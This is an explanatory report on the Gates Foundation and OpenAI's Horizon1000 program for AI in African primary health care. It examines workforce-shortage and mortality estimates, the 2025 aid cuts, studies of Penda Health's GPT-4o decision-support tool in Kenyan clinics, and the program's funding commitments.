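# Horizon1000: the Gates Foundation and OpenAI program for AI in African primary health care

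## Before 2026: staff shortages, aid cuts and the two partners

Horizon1000 is a Gates Foundation and OpenAI program that aims to bring AI tools to primary health care clinics in several African countries, beginning with Rwanda. The partners announced it in January 2026 and committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support. They aim to reach 1,000 clinics and the communities around them by 2028.

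The case for the program starts with a staff shortage. OpenAI's announcement, *Horizon 1000* (2026), put the shortfall in sub-Saharan Africa at about 5.6 million health workers. In *Expanding access to health care through AI*, Bill Gates put it at "nearly 6 million" and wrote that poor-quality care contributes to 6 to 8 million deaths a year in low- and middle-income countries. The shortage and death estimates both come from research older than the program, and both need some explanation.

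### Who staffs the clinics

Primary health care is the first level of care, provided in local clinics or at home before any referral to a hospital. Many countries in sub-Saharan Africa organize it by health district (Bello, De Lepeleire et al., 2021, *The expanding movement of primary care physicians operating at the first line*). Small and medium-sized facilities, called dispensaries, health centers or clinics depending on the country, should handle most of what people need. A district hospital takes the patients they refer.

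Few of the people who work in these facilities are doctors. Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.3 physicians per 10,000 inhabitants in 2017, up from 1.2 in 2000, and governments long ago began giving nurses and other staff work that a doctor would do elsewhere, a practice known as task-shifting. Bello and colleagues found more doctors settling in first-line clinics, partly because governments could not afford to hire them, but nurses have provided most of the care at this level for decades.

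Some countries also have clinical officers, mid-level clinicians who diagnose and treat patients without a full medical degree. The job began in Uganda in 1918 and Kenya in 1928 as a response to rural staff shortages, according to Cele and Sujee's *A critical pedagogy approach to reimagining professionalism in clinical associate/clinical officer training* (2026). Clinical officers' duties vary by country and can include emergency care and some surgery. Nigeria relies on other grades. *Curriculum and training needs of mid-level health workers in Africa* reports that community health officers and extension workers make up 42% of primary care staff there, and nurses only 8%.

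Community health workers are local people with some training, usually neither nurses nor doctors, who give their neighbors basic care and advice and link households to clinics. About 70% are women, according to *Reinforcing community health workers program in africa for universal health coverage* (2024), by Ngongo, Dereje and colleagues at the African Union's public health agency. *Community health worker denominations* reports that Ethiopia employs its equivalents on salaries, while Uganda's are closer to volunteers. Across low- and middle-income countries, only about half of those who deliver government-supported services draw a salary, according to *Eliminating ghost workers and optimizing resources to strengthen Community Health Worker programs*. Gates wants Horizon1000's tools to reach clinics, communities and people's homes, so the intended users include nurses, part-time volunteers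 and patients.

### Where the 5.6 million comes from

Neither partner cited a source for the shortfall, but the figure matches a study by staff of the World Health Organization (WHO) and others. *Projected health workforce requirements and shortage for addressing the disease burden* (Asamani, Bediakon and colleagues, 2024) estimated that WHO's African Region needed 9.75 million health workers in 2022 and had 4.17 million in the occupations considered, a difference of 5.58 million. Gates's "nearly 6 million" is probably the same number rounded up. The region differs slightly from sub-Saharan Africa because it includes Algeria and leaves out Sudan and Somalia.

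The 4.17 million is a headcount, though a patchy one in some countries. The 9.75 million is a model's answer to the question of how many workers it would take to treat everyone who is ill. For each condition and each occupation, the calculation comes down to this:

workers needed = (people × share with the condition × treatments per patient per year × the occupation's share of the work) ÷ treatments one worker can give in a year

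In a hypothetical district of 100,000 people, 10% have a condition that calls for four nurse visits a year, or 40,000 visits in total. If a visit takes half an hour and a nurse has 1,600 hours a year for patients, one nurse can manage 3,200 visits, so the district needs 12.5 nurses for that condition alone. Asamani and colleagues did this calculation for 2,602 combinations of condition, occupation and treatment, then added up the results for 47 countries. Disease rates came from public global datasets. A panel of 25 experts set the time each treatment should take, with a short time for a highly skilled worker and a long one for a novice. The main estimate uses the average.

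The estimate depends heavily on the assumed disease rates and how fast staff work. The region needed 6.9 million workers in 2022 if disease rates were low and staff worked at expert speed, but 14.5 million if rates were high and staff worked at novice speed. The shortfall could therefore be anywhere from about 2.7 million to 10.3 million, a range too wide to support a figure as precise as 5.6 million. Asamani and colleagues concede that nobody checked the experts' times in the field and that these may describe an ideal clinic, which could overstate the need. Their data could also understate it, because much disease in poor countries goes undetected and the model doesn't count it.

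About three in five of the missing workers are nurses, and about one in eight is a doctor. The estimate for community health workers is less certain. Asamani and colleagues estimated that 1.06 million are needed, while Ngongo and colleagues put the need at 2 million, with fewer than half that number in place. The estimates may differ partly because Asamani and colleagues assumed that community health workers work full time, and most do not.

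An older WHO estimate, published in 2016, put Africa's shortage of health workers at 4.2 million in 2013, rising to 6.1 million by 2030, according to *Community health workers at the dawn of a new era*. WHO simplified the calculation by applying one threshold, 4.45 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, to every country. *Forecasting imbalances in the global health labor market and devising policy responses* (Scheffler, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) explains that this staffing level is associated with good coverage of twelve health indicators. Asamani and colleagues also estimated a shortage of 6.1 million for 2030, but they defined need very differently, so the match is weaker confirmation than it appears.

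The shortfall of 5.6 million health workers is not a count of vacant jobs. Much of the problem is that governments lack the money to employ the people they train. In ten African countries with labor market studies, 27% of health graduates had no work. WHO's *Africa's health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026) reports 943,000 unemployed health workers on the continent in 2024 and lowers the projected 2030 shortage to 5.85 million.

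Gates has argued that even the most aggressive hiring and training could not close the gap in the foreseeable future, and the model's results partly support this. If countries employed every graduate, the 2030 shortage would fall by only 14%. If they doubled the output of their schools and hired 90% of the graduates, it would fall by 40%, to 3.6 million. But WHO also estimated that closing the gap would cost roughly $4 more per person per year, which makes it look more like a budget problem than an impossibility. In the formula, an AI tool would affect only the number of patients one worker can treat, which would rise if the tool saves time.

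### Deaths from poor care

Gates credited the figure of 6 to 8 million deaths to WHO. WHO's *Five functions to improve quality of care* (2021) and *Quality health services* (2025) both give 5.7 to 8.4 million a year. The calculation appeared earlier in *Crossing the Global Quality Chasm* (2018), a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which commissioned it from a team at Harvard.

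The team counted only people who had already reached a health service, so the figure excludes everyone who died without seeing a nurse or doctor. It combines deaths from ineffective care and deaths from unsafe care. For ineffective care, the team estimated how many deaths from a list of major conditions better treatment would have prevented. They counted every death from conditions that should not be fatal with good care, such as diarrhea in small children, but only the deaths above the rate in rich countries for conditions where good care just improves the odds, such as heart attacks. This gave 5.4 million deaths. For unsafe care, they estimated how often six kinds of harm to patients, such as falls and infections, occur and kill, which gave another 2.6 million.

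Injuries (2.1 million deaths) and urinary infections from catheters (1.6 million) account for nearly half of the total. Those are mostly hospital matters, and better advice in a village clinic would prevent few of these deaths. The total also covers the whole developing world. For Africa alone, Asamani and colleagues cite 2.5 million avertable deaths a year, 48% of them (about 1.2 million) from poor care and the rest from lack of access. Their source, *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era* (Kruk, Gage and colleagues, 2018), used a separate method based on how often patients with the same disease die in different countries. For a program in African clinics, 1.2 million is the more relevant number, though it too includes hospital deaths.

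The National Academies committee thought its total was probably too low, since it had no data for many conditions. The estimate is also rough because most poor countries had no published studies of patient safety, so the committee had to apply rates from a few countries to the rest.

WHO reported in 2026 that African health workers diagnose about 62% of cases correctly and treat 40% of those appropriately, so only about a quarter of patients get both the right diagnosis and the right treatment. Lack of knowledge may not fully explain these errors. The National Academies committee described a study from rural India in which 72.4% of practitioners, given a written case of diarrhea, said they would prescribe oral rehydration salts, the cheap standard remedy. When trained actors came in with the same complaint, 17.4% offered it. Most of these practitioners knew the right treatment but did something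 else. Researchers call this the know-do gap, and software that only tells clinicians what they already know may not close it.

### The aid cuts of 2025

The United States had for a decade supplied around 35% of the money that governments, funds and foundations gave each year for health in poorer countries, according to Think Global Health (2025). In 2025, the Trump administration shut down USAID, the main US foreign aid agency, and other Western governments also cut aid. In *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, Adegoke (2026) discussed the program in the context of these cuts and added that nobody had tested whether AI tools could make up for the lost aid.

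USAID had closed by the time of the launch, but the size of the overall fall in health aid was an estimate that had already changed once. In July 2025 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research institute at the University of Washington, put the fall at 21% in a single year, with US financing down 67%, or more than $9 billion. Euronews (2025) gave IHME's estimate for sub-Saharan Africa as 25%. Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025) noted that IHME called its figures preliminary. By December the estimate had risen to 26.9%, the number in the Gates Foundation's *With Child Deaths Projected to Rise for the First Time This Century* (2025). Launch coverage, including iAfrica's, rounded this to "nearly 27%" and attributed it to the foundation, but IHME had again done the modeling.

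IHME's 26.9% figure was a well-informed projection for a year that had not ended. According to the notes in the Gates Foundation's *2025 Data Sources* (2025), IHME used budgets, payment records and the cuts that 24 donor governments had announced by October 17, 2025. It assumed that each donor's health aid fell in proportion to its total aid, which would be wrong for a government that cut road building but protected health. The projection has held up reasonably well as a rough estimate. OECD data later reported in Health Policy Watch's *Record ODA Cuts* show that direct government aid of all kinds to sub-Saharan Africa fell 26.3%. According to Think Global Health, African countries lost the most US health money in dollar terms, and HIV programs lost the largest share of their funding.

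Figures for child deaths need more careful reading, because the gap between what was measured and what was modelled is wider. Michigan Public (2025) reported that deaths before the age of five fell from nearly 10 million a year in 2000 to under 5 million in 2020. The foundation gave a figure of 4.6 million for 2024. These numbers are estimates too, but they are based on surveys, censuses and death registers, and a separate United Nations series also falls every year from 2000 to 2024.

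The figure for 2025, 4.8 million, is instead a projection, made before anyone had counted that year's deaths. IHME looked at how few child deaths countries had achieved at each level of health spending in the past, assumed that each country would keep using its money about as efficiently as before, and calculated how many more children would die with less of it. The projected rise is not evidence that the cuts killed children, because the model already assumes that lower spending leads to more deaths. That link is plausible, and the estimate of its strength draws on past data. The foundation's December release said only that deaths were "projected to rise," but at the launch Cyprus Mail reported that, according to Gates, the cuts "had contributed to" the first rise in child deaths this century. The foundation also used the modeling to warn of 12 million additional child deaths by 2045 if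 health aid stays 20% below its 2024 level, and 16 million if it stays 30% below.

### The foundation and the company

The Gates Foundation, based in Seattle, is one of the largest private funders of global health. In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that it would spend about $200 billion over 20 years and close at the end of 2045. Mark Suzman is its chief executive and Gates is its chair. Reports sometimes confuse the two roles or use old titles. For example, the Rwandan outlet KT Press published Gates's launch text with a byline calling him "Co-chair" of the "Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation," a name the foundation had dropped.

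Less than seven weeks before the launch, Gates had set out the foundation's response to the cuts: "we have to do more with less, now." Primary health care came first among the investments he recommended, which also included routine vaccination and new uses of data. An AI program for clinics fits that list, but it is small compared with the cuts. The estimated loss of US health money in 2025 alone was more than 180 times the $50 million the partners committed for the years to 2028.

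OpenAI makes ChatGPT and is led by chief executive Sam Altman. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a business under the nonprofit. A reorganization in October 2025 left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the company and the power to appoint its board. Gates and OpenAI presented the company as the partner in their launch announcements and did not mention the OpenAI Foundation.

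### Language models and decision support

OpenAI's main products are large language models. A developer trains such a model on a vast amount of text to predict how a passage continues, then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The trained model can summarize a clinician's notes written in ordinary language, or suggest what illness they point to. The main worry in medicine is that it can also produce fluent answers that are wrong.

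The partners had two uses for AI in mind. The first was paperwork. Gates described software that transcribes a consultation, summarizes it and fills in the forms, which would save a short-staffed clinic some hours. The second was clinical decision support, which is software that checks or comments on a diagnosis or treatment but leaves the decision to the clinician. OpenAI wrote of helping health workers "navigate complex guidelines." Decision support is much older than language models. Earlier systems followed fixed rules, such as warning when two prescribed drugs interact badly, and needed data entered in set fields. A language model can work from free text, so it can comment on a whole case as a nurse or clinical officer wrote it down, provided the text is digital. A clinic with an electronic medical record, the computer system that holds patient notes, can send them to the model as the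 clinician types, but in a clinic that keeps notes on paper, somebody first has to enter or dictate the case.

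## 2024 and 2025: the first large test of a language model in Kenyan clinics

When the partners announced Horizon1000, the main evidence about language models in African clinics came from Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. In 2024 Penda added AI Consult, a decision support tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to its electronic medical record. OpenAI later funded a study of a redesigned version and helped analyze the results. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 patient visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. As far as they knew, nobody had studied such a tool in live patient care before.

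The result is solid, but it covers only errors that physicians found in written records, and the study detected no clear difference in how patients fared. Two other studies cover the tool's first version. Both were published in journals shortly after Horizon1000's launch in January 2026, though one had been available as a preprint since 2025.

### The first version, and why clinicians skipped it

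Penda opened in 2012. Its clinics are open around the clock and together handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who in Kenya has completed three years of study and one year of supervised practice. Penda switched to electronic medical records in 2017, and in 2019 and 2020 it added fixed-rule reminders for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from about 40%, the national level, to over 90%, although Penda was running other quality programs at the same time. But clinical officers see nearly every kind of condition, and the rules covered only a few.

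The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, ran only when a clinician clicked a button and chose a long consultation, a short summary or a treatment plan. (Penda added a fourth option, feedback on the notes, that September.) The record system then sent the details of the visit to GPT-4o and showed the answer in a text box.

Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, tracked the button's use over eight months and 258,106 visits. The share of visits in which clinicians pressed it rose from 4% to 47%. The researchers also spoke to 42 staff from eight clinics, most of them clinical officers, to find out what limited its use.

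Clinicians often didn't consult the tool because they felt confident handling a case that looked familiar. Some saved it for complicated patients, and others occasionally used it to confirm a decision. The drawback is that clinicians who are confident but wrong don't consult it.

Clinicians also lost trust when the advice did not fit Kenya. The model sometimes recommended medicines not sold there or tests that small clinics can't do, and some of its advice on rehydration and diabetes differed from the national protocol. It mistook Zefcolin, a local cough syrup, for an antibiotic. Slow or broken internet connections delayed answers. Seven of the staff recalled early skepticism or fear, including fear that the tool would replace them.

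The people interviewed said that repeated training and support from colleagues eased those doubts. Shorter answers also helped. Penda had created the summary option after clinicians complained about length, and they chose it for 61% of their requests, compared with 15% for the long consultation. These changes happened over the same months, so the study cannot separate their effects. Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the answers they rated, but they rated fewer than a third of all answers, and a thumbs-up from a busy user is weak evidence that the advice was right.

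### The 2024 safety evaluation

A panel of 30 Kenyan physicians, whom Penda recruited through a public advertisement, provided a better test of the advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covers July to September 2024, when clinicians used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations. The panel reviewed 1,469 of these consultations. For each one, a physician compared the clinician's notes before the request, the model's answer and the final notes.

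| What the physicians found | Encounters | Share of 1,469 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice fully or mostly in line with local guidelines | 1,455 | 99% |
| Advice that fully addressed the clinical problem | 1,213 | 83% |
| Fabricated or clinically inaccurate content | 50 | 3.4% |
| A potentially harmful recommendation | 115 | 7.8% |

An answer that "mostly" followed the guidelines counted as in line with them even if one of its recommendations was unsafe, so the first and last rows can both be true. The physicians considered 37 of the 115 harmful recommendations a major concern and the other 78 a minor one. The most common problems were unsuitable medicines and failure to mention a serious alternative diagnosis. Many of the fabrications were misread abbreviations. In one, the model read "FGC," a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition," as "female genital circumcision."

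Clinicians followed the harmful advice, fully or partly, in 67 of the 115 cases. Penda's quality team then checked follow-up records and incident reports and found no patient harmed as a result.

The clinicians' own notes were riskier than the model's answers. In 547 encounters (37%), the panel found a safety concern in what the clinician had written before asking for help. The model's advice led the clinician to remove that risk, fully or partly, in 118 of them. The tool helped in more encounters than it harmed, but clinicians acted on 58% of its harmful recommendations, compared with only 22% of risky notes that became safer. Agweyu and colleagues concluded that clinicians were much more likely to follow harmful guidance.

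That comparison is probably too harsh. When the researchers rechecked the cases that reviewers had flagged as major, most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician can follow that kind of advice without changing anything, whereas good advice usually calls for a change. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters. In 362 encounters, they continued with a risky plan despite helpful guidance from the model.

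The harm figures also depend on who is judging. Penda's quality team had earlier rated 99 answers from the same version and found none harmful, whereas at the panel's rate about eight would have been. One reviewer raised 10 of the panel's 37 major concerns.

The panel reviewed only the long consultations, which clinicians used least of the three options available from the start, so its rates may not hold for the short summaries that most clinicians read. The evaluation also had no comparison group of visits without the tool. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have saved the tool for harder cases, and they call for a controlled trial. Running the model cost about half a US cent per encounter, excluding engineering, equipment and support.

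### How the 2025 version works

In January 2025 Penda rebuilt AI Consult to run automatically. The new version checks a visit at five stages: vital signs and main complaint, history and examination, tests, diagnosis, and treatment. When the clinician fills in one of the main fields and moves to another, the record system calls GPT-4o in the background.

Penda arrived at this timing by trial and error. It first called the model only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

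Each call sends the model Penda's instructions for that stage and the patient's data so far: age, sex, any recorded pregnancy, vital signs, and any notes, test results, diagnoses and prescriptions the clinician has entered. Penda trains clinicians to keep names and other identifiers out of their notes, though Korom and colleagues report possible identifiers in about 5 of every 10,000 notes. Every call starts a new conversation, so the model has no record of its earlier comments on the same visit. That may be why one clinician complained that it "keeps on changing the approach of management."

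The instructions describe where the model is used, what the clinic can and can't do, and which problems call for which alert, with worked examples. They also correct known mistakes. For example, the treatment instructions now state that Zefcolin is a cough syrup. Penda did not retrain the model and so could replace it with another while changing little else.

The model returns one color, a reason and a suggested action:

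- Green means no concerns. A check mark appears, mainly so that the clinician doesn't sit waiting for a warning.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the clinician can open the message or ignore it.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient. A message pops up, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before going on.

The clinician makes every decision. After acknowledging a red alert, he or she can keep the plan or change it, and the model checks any changed plan again. Penda counts a visit as "left in red" if the last check at any stage was red.

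Much of the design work went into deciding what should count as red. If alerts are too frequent, clinicians stop reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue. In early tests the model raised red alerts over gaps in the patient's history that were reasonable to point out but more than a busy clinic could fix, so Penda loosened the rule. Because the rules are written in ordinary prose, they can be inconsistent. For a patient with a cough and no recorded breathing rate, the first-stage instructions call for yellow in one place and red in another.

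Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it answers quickly, and later cut the average response time to under three seconds. GPT-4o was already behind OpenAI's best model when the study came out in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the company's o3 model scored twice as high as GPT-4o on HealthBench, OpenAI's own test of health conversations.

### One visit, step by step

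Suppose a mother brings in a two-year-old girl who has had diarrhea for two days. The clinical officer enters the girl's temperature, pulse, weight and complaint. A yellow bell appears because he hasn't measured her upper arm, a quick check for malnutrition. He opens the message, measures the arm, enters a normal result and gets a green check mark.

He then writes up the history and examination but forgets to note how many stools the girl has passed. The yellow bell comes back. This time he ignores it and orders a stool test and a blood count, which the model marks green. The stool test shows no parasites, but the blood count shows low hemoglobin, a sign of anemia.

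The clinical officer enters "gastroenteritis" as the diagnosis and moves to the next field. A red message interrupts him because the blood count points to anemia, which his diagnosis doesn't include. He acknowledges the message and adds anemia, and the next check comes back green.

For treatment, he enters oral rehydration salts, zinc, a plan for the anemia, and metronidazole, a drug for certain bacterial and parasitic infections. Another red message appears because nothing in the record suggests such an infection. He could acknowledge the message and prescribe metronidazole anyway, but he deletes the drug, and the girl goes home with the rest of the treatment.

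This visit is invented, but Korom and colleagues describe real ones in which clinicians made each of the last two corrections. The second is more interesting because it bears on the know-do gap. An alert that appears as a clinician prescribes is more likely to interrupt a bad habit than a written guideline is.

### The 2025 error study

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. After some clinicians left, 57 had the tool and 49 did not. The tool still ran in the background for the second group, without showing its alerts, so the researchers could see which ones those clinicians would have received. The visits in the two groups add up to 39,579, so the published total of 39,849 appears to be a mistake.

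OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to judge a random sample of 5,666 visits. They saw only the written record, without the patient's identity, and did not know that some clinicians had an AI tool and others did not. They scored each visit from 1 to 5 on history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

That definition covers a wide range of mistakes. A treatment plan could score 2 for a minor dosing mistake or for an antibiotic that acts on more kinds of bacteria than necessary. It could score 1 for a serious overdose, or for any antibiotic when the record gave no reason for one. A plan with a safe drug that was not the standard first choice scored 3, which did not count as an error.

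The headline percentages are relative reductions, which are hard to interpret without the underlying error rates. Readers can calculate those rates from two published figures, the relative reduction and the number of visits it takes to avoid one error.

error rate without the tool = (1 ÷ visits per error avoided) ÷ relative reduction

For diagnosis, clinicians with AI Consult avoided one error in every 18.1 visits, which is 5.5 errors per 100 visits. If 5.5 is 16% of the original rate, that rate was about 34.5%. The same sum for all four areas gives these approximate rates for March 1 onward, the period behind the headline results:

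| Area | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 34.5% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, a drop of seven percentage points in treatment errors would mean about 29,000 fewer visits with an error. But half of the visits still had a treatment error with the tool switched on. The true reduction in errors could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 24% for diagnosis and from 7% to 18% for treatment. Both reductions remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients, but the small improvement in tests became too uncertain to rule out chance.

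The physicians also recorded the types of mistakes they saw. They found unsuitable medicines in 52% of visits with the tool and 59% without it, and a probably wrong main diagnosis in 23% with it and 26.5% without. Other mistakes, such as wrong doses, were about as common in both groups. Clinicians missed a relevant second diagnosis in about 27% of visits with or without the tool. This is surprising because Penda instructs the model to raise a red alert for such omissions, and the missed anemia is one of the study's showcase examples. The tool can catch these cases, but the ratings don't show that it did so often enough to lower the overall rate.

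### Software or coaching?

The improvement took time to appear after Penda switched the tool on. In February, when clinicians had received training but little follow-up, diagnostic errors fell by 6% and treatment errors by 4%, but both decreases could have been due to chance. At the start, clinicians who could see the red alerts ended 35% to 40% of visits with one unresolved, about the same as colleagues who couldn't see them.

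Part of the problem was technical. When many clinicians used the tool at once, answers arrived too late to be useful, and Penda had to rewrite some of the software. Some clinicians' habits also contributed, because they wrote up the visit after the patient had already collected the medicine.

In March, Penda began a campaign to get clinicians to act on the alerts. Respected colleagues at each clinic promoted the tool and coached people one on one. Managers told each clinician what share of their visits ended in red and how that compared with others. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

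Korom and colleagues regard this kind of support as essential to the tool's success, and the timing supports their view. But Penda aimed the coaching at clinicians who had AI Consult, so the 16% and 13% reductions reflect the combined effect of the software, coaching and comparison with peers. No one knows how much coaching would have achieved without a language model. Installing the software was the easier part of the job, which matters for a program that plans to reach 1,000 clinics.

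### Errors in records and outcomes for patients

The study did not show that fewer errors made patients healthier. Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, but only about 39% answered. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Rates of unplanned return visits were also nearly the same.

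Korom and colleagues reply that the study was too small to detect a difference of that size, that follow-up was short and that too many patients didn't respond. These are fair points. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, so only a very large study is likely to show a benefit. Patients' own reports can also mislead. Those who had received an unsuitable medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only suitable ones (12.3%), perhaps because they left with what they had wanted. Korom and colleagues asked for larger studies built around patient outcomes. In July 2026, Michigan Public covered a randomized trial of nearly 10,000 encounters at Penda that examined the same question.

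Reports of serious incidents are too few to settle the matter. Staff filed 12 during the study, seven about patients in the AI Consult group and five about patients in the comparison group. One patient in each group died. In both cases the model had produced red alerts that might have helped. The clinician in the comparison group could not see them, and it is unclear whether the other clinician did, because the alerts were unreliable at that early stage. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but they found three in which it missed a problem, one of which was a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

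### How far to trust the ratings

Some of the measured improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. AI Consult pushes clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The physicians judged care from those notes alone, so a clinician who asked the right questions but recorded few of the answers would look worse than one who recorded them all. This matters most for history-taking, which showed the largest improvement, 32%. The treatment results are less affected because prescriptions are recorded either way, though a fuller note can make the same prescription look better justified.

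Korom and colleagues treat fuller notes as a gain in their own right, with some reason, since the next clinician relies on them. Ratings of the visits by two OpenAI models showed larger reductions in treatment errors (19% and 21.5%) than the physicians' ratings did, and the researchers suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model would rate highly. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the first check at any stage came back red fell from 45% to 35%. The researchers interpret this as a sign that clinicians were learning better medicine, but it may partly reflect clinicians learning what to type to avoid a red result.

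The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Pairs of them scored between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper describes this as fair but not excellent, despite the training and reference examples the physicians received. The disagreement makes the absolute error rates uncertain. It is less of a problem for the comparison between groups, because the physicians didn't know which group they were rating and had no reason to favor one. Random disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one.

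Ten of the study's 18 authors worked for Penda and seven for OpenAI, so the authors had a stake in the result. The other author worked for Nairobi County. OpenAI also paid for the study and chose the raters. The main protections against bias were that clinicians were randomly assigned to groups and that the raters did not know the assignments. The team published its analysis code but withheld the patient data for privacy reasons. Isaac Kohane, a Harvard professor of biomedical informatics, praised the study's scale and real-world setting in Time. He had a connection to the work, as he is thanked in the paper for his comments on it.

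### Longer visits and an unusual clinic

Visits took longer with AI Consult, which matters because of the staff shortage. The median visit took 16.4 minutes of a clinician's time with the tool and 13.0 without it, an increase of 26%. Most of the extra time went into visits with many alerts, where clinicians were presumably fixing what the tool had pointed out. Korom and colleagues call this a trade-off between quality and time that needs more study. If clinicians' time limits how many patients a clinic can see, visits of that length would mean about a fifth fewer patients a day. The best evidence available at the launch was therefore for a tool that improved the records of visits but made the visits longer. AI Consult was built to prevent mistakes, however, and the transcription software that Gates described might well save time.

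Penda is also an unusually good place to try such a tool. It had years of experience with electronic records and automated reminders, its own technical and quality teams, and laboratories and pharmacies on site, so clinicians could usually act on the tool's advice. All three studies warn against assuming the same results elsewhere. Agweyu and colleagues expect different results where clinics have fewer resources, and Obong’o and colleagues recommend checking electricity, internet access and equipment before installing anything. Clinicians told them that even at Penda the tool was hard to use whenever the network went down.

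## January 2026: what the Gates Foundation and OpenAI promised

OpenAI announced Horizon1000 in a short post on its website, and Bill Gates wrote a somewhat longer one for his blog, Gates Notes. Neither post contains a budget, a timetable or a list of clinics. Many of the details that reporters repeated come from Gates's remarks at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 21, 2026.

OpenAI dated its announcement a day earlier, January 20, probably because of time zones. Lichtenberg's *Gates Foundation, OpenAI unveil $50 million ‘Horizon 1000’ initiative* (2026) appeared in Fortune at midnight Eastern time, when it was still January 20 in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based.

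Both texts give the same main terms of $50 million to reach 1,000 clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda. OpenAI sounded more tentative, calling the program a "pilot" and its goal "ambitious." Gates used neither word and wrote about speeding up the adoption of AI tools.

Horizon1000 sounds more like the first stage of a rollout than an experiment. A pilot normally tests whether something works before anyone decides to expand it, but the partners set the number of clinics in advance and named no result that would make them stop. Gates also told the Davos audience that the $50 million was "just the beginning" (Cullinan, 2026, *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions to African Healthcare*). The start in Rwanda is closer to a pilot in size, with more than 50 clinics according to Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI powered technology in clinics* (2026).

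### How much money, and over how long

OpenAI and Gates both wrote "$50 million." But *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health* (Jerving, 2026) and GeekWire (2026) reported "up to $50 million," a weaker promise that the partners could keep even if they spent less. The two reports used nearly identical wording, so they may have drawn on the same press material, in which case the partners described their commitment in two ways at once.

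The spending period is equally vague. Gates wrote of "the next few years," while Africanews, drawing on Associated Press reporting, gave two years. Adegoke wrote of putting AI into 1,000 clinics "within four years," which is too long, since even the end of 2028 was less than three years away. Two years is right if "by 2028" means by the start of that year, but three budget years, 2026 through 2028, would fit if it means by the end.

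Neither partner said how much of the $50 million each would contribute or how much of it is cash, and none of the launch reports gave a split. The missing split matters more than the words "up to" because the total combines money with technology and technical support. A clinic can't use free access to a language model to buy tablets or pay a trainer. If OpenAI supplied half of the total as model access, valued at the price it charges customers, only $25 million would be left for everything else, and OpenAI could spend well under $25 million providing that access.

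It is also unclear which part of OpenAI is paying. The launch texts name only the company, but Gates said in Davos that Horizon1000 was one of OpenAI's first initiatives "on the philanthropic side" and that OpenAI's foundation was hiring staff. The OpenAI Foundation may be contributing, but he did not say so directly.

### What the grants database shows

The Gates Foundation publishes the purpose and amount of each grant it makes. Three of its grants pay for AI in primary health care, or for the data systems behind it, in Rwanda and Kenya: *eFiche Limited* (2025), *Clinton Health Access Initiative Inc* (2025) and *AMREF Health Africa* (2026).

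| Recipient | Date | Amount | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eFiche, Kigali | November 2025 | $2,213,251 | 36 months | AI to improve health workers' decisions, efficiency and patients' access to care in Rwanda |
| Clinton Health Access Initiative, Boston | November 2025 | $4,303,227 | 36 months | Rwanda's National Health Intelligence Center and the health ministry's AI lab |
| AMREF Health Africa, Nairobi | August 2026 | $3,694,404 | 35 months | Deployment and adoption of AI tools for health workers in Kenya |

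None of the three grant descriptions mentions Horizon1000. The grants total $10.2 million, about a fifth of the promised $50 million. The eFiche grant closely matches the program's purpose and runs until late 2028, but the foundation made it two months before the launch. The AMREF grant came after the launch and covers a country that Gates had named as a later site, but it runs until mid-2029. It is unclear how much of this money, if any, the foundation is counting toward the $50 million.

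A larger grant in Kigali was probably for the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, not Horizon1000. Gates Foundation's *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2025) records $7,374,838 over 34 months, and the foundation had pledged the hub up to $7.5 million over three years. The New Times, a Kigali newspaper, listed the hub and Horizon1000 as separate projects in an article republished as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

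### Who does what, and where next

OpenAI is to supply the technology and expertise, and the Gates Foundation is to oversee the work in each country with that country's government, according to a Nation Media Group report carried by Zawya (2026). The partners do not describe this division of roles in their own texts, but it fits what each does. OpenAI builds models, and the foundation has long paid local organizations and international charities to run health programs, as in the grants above.

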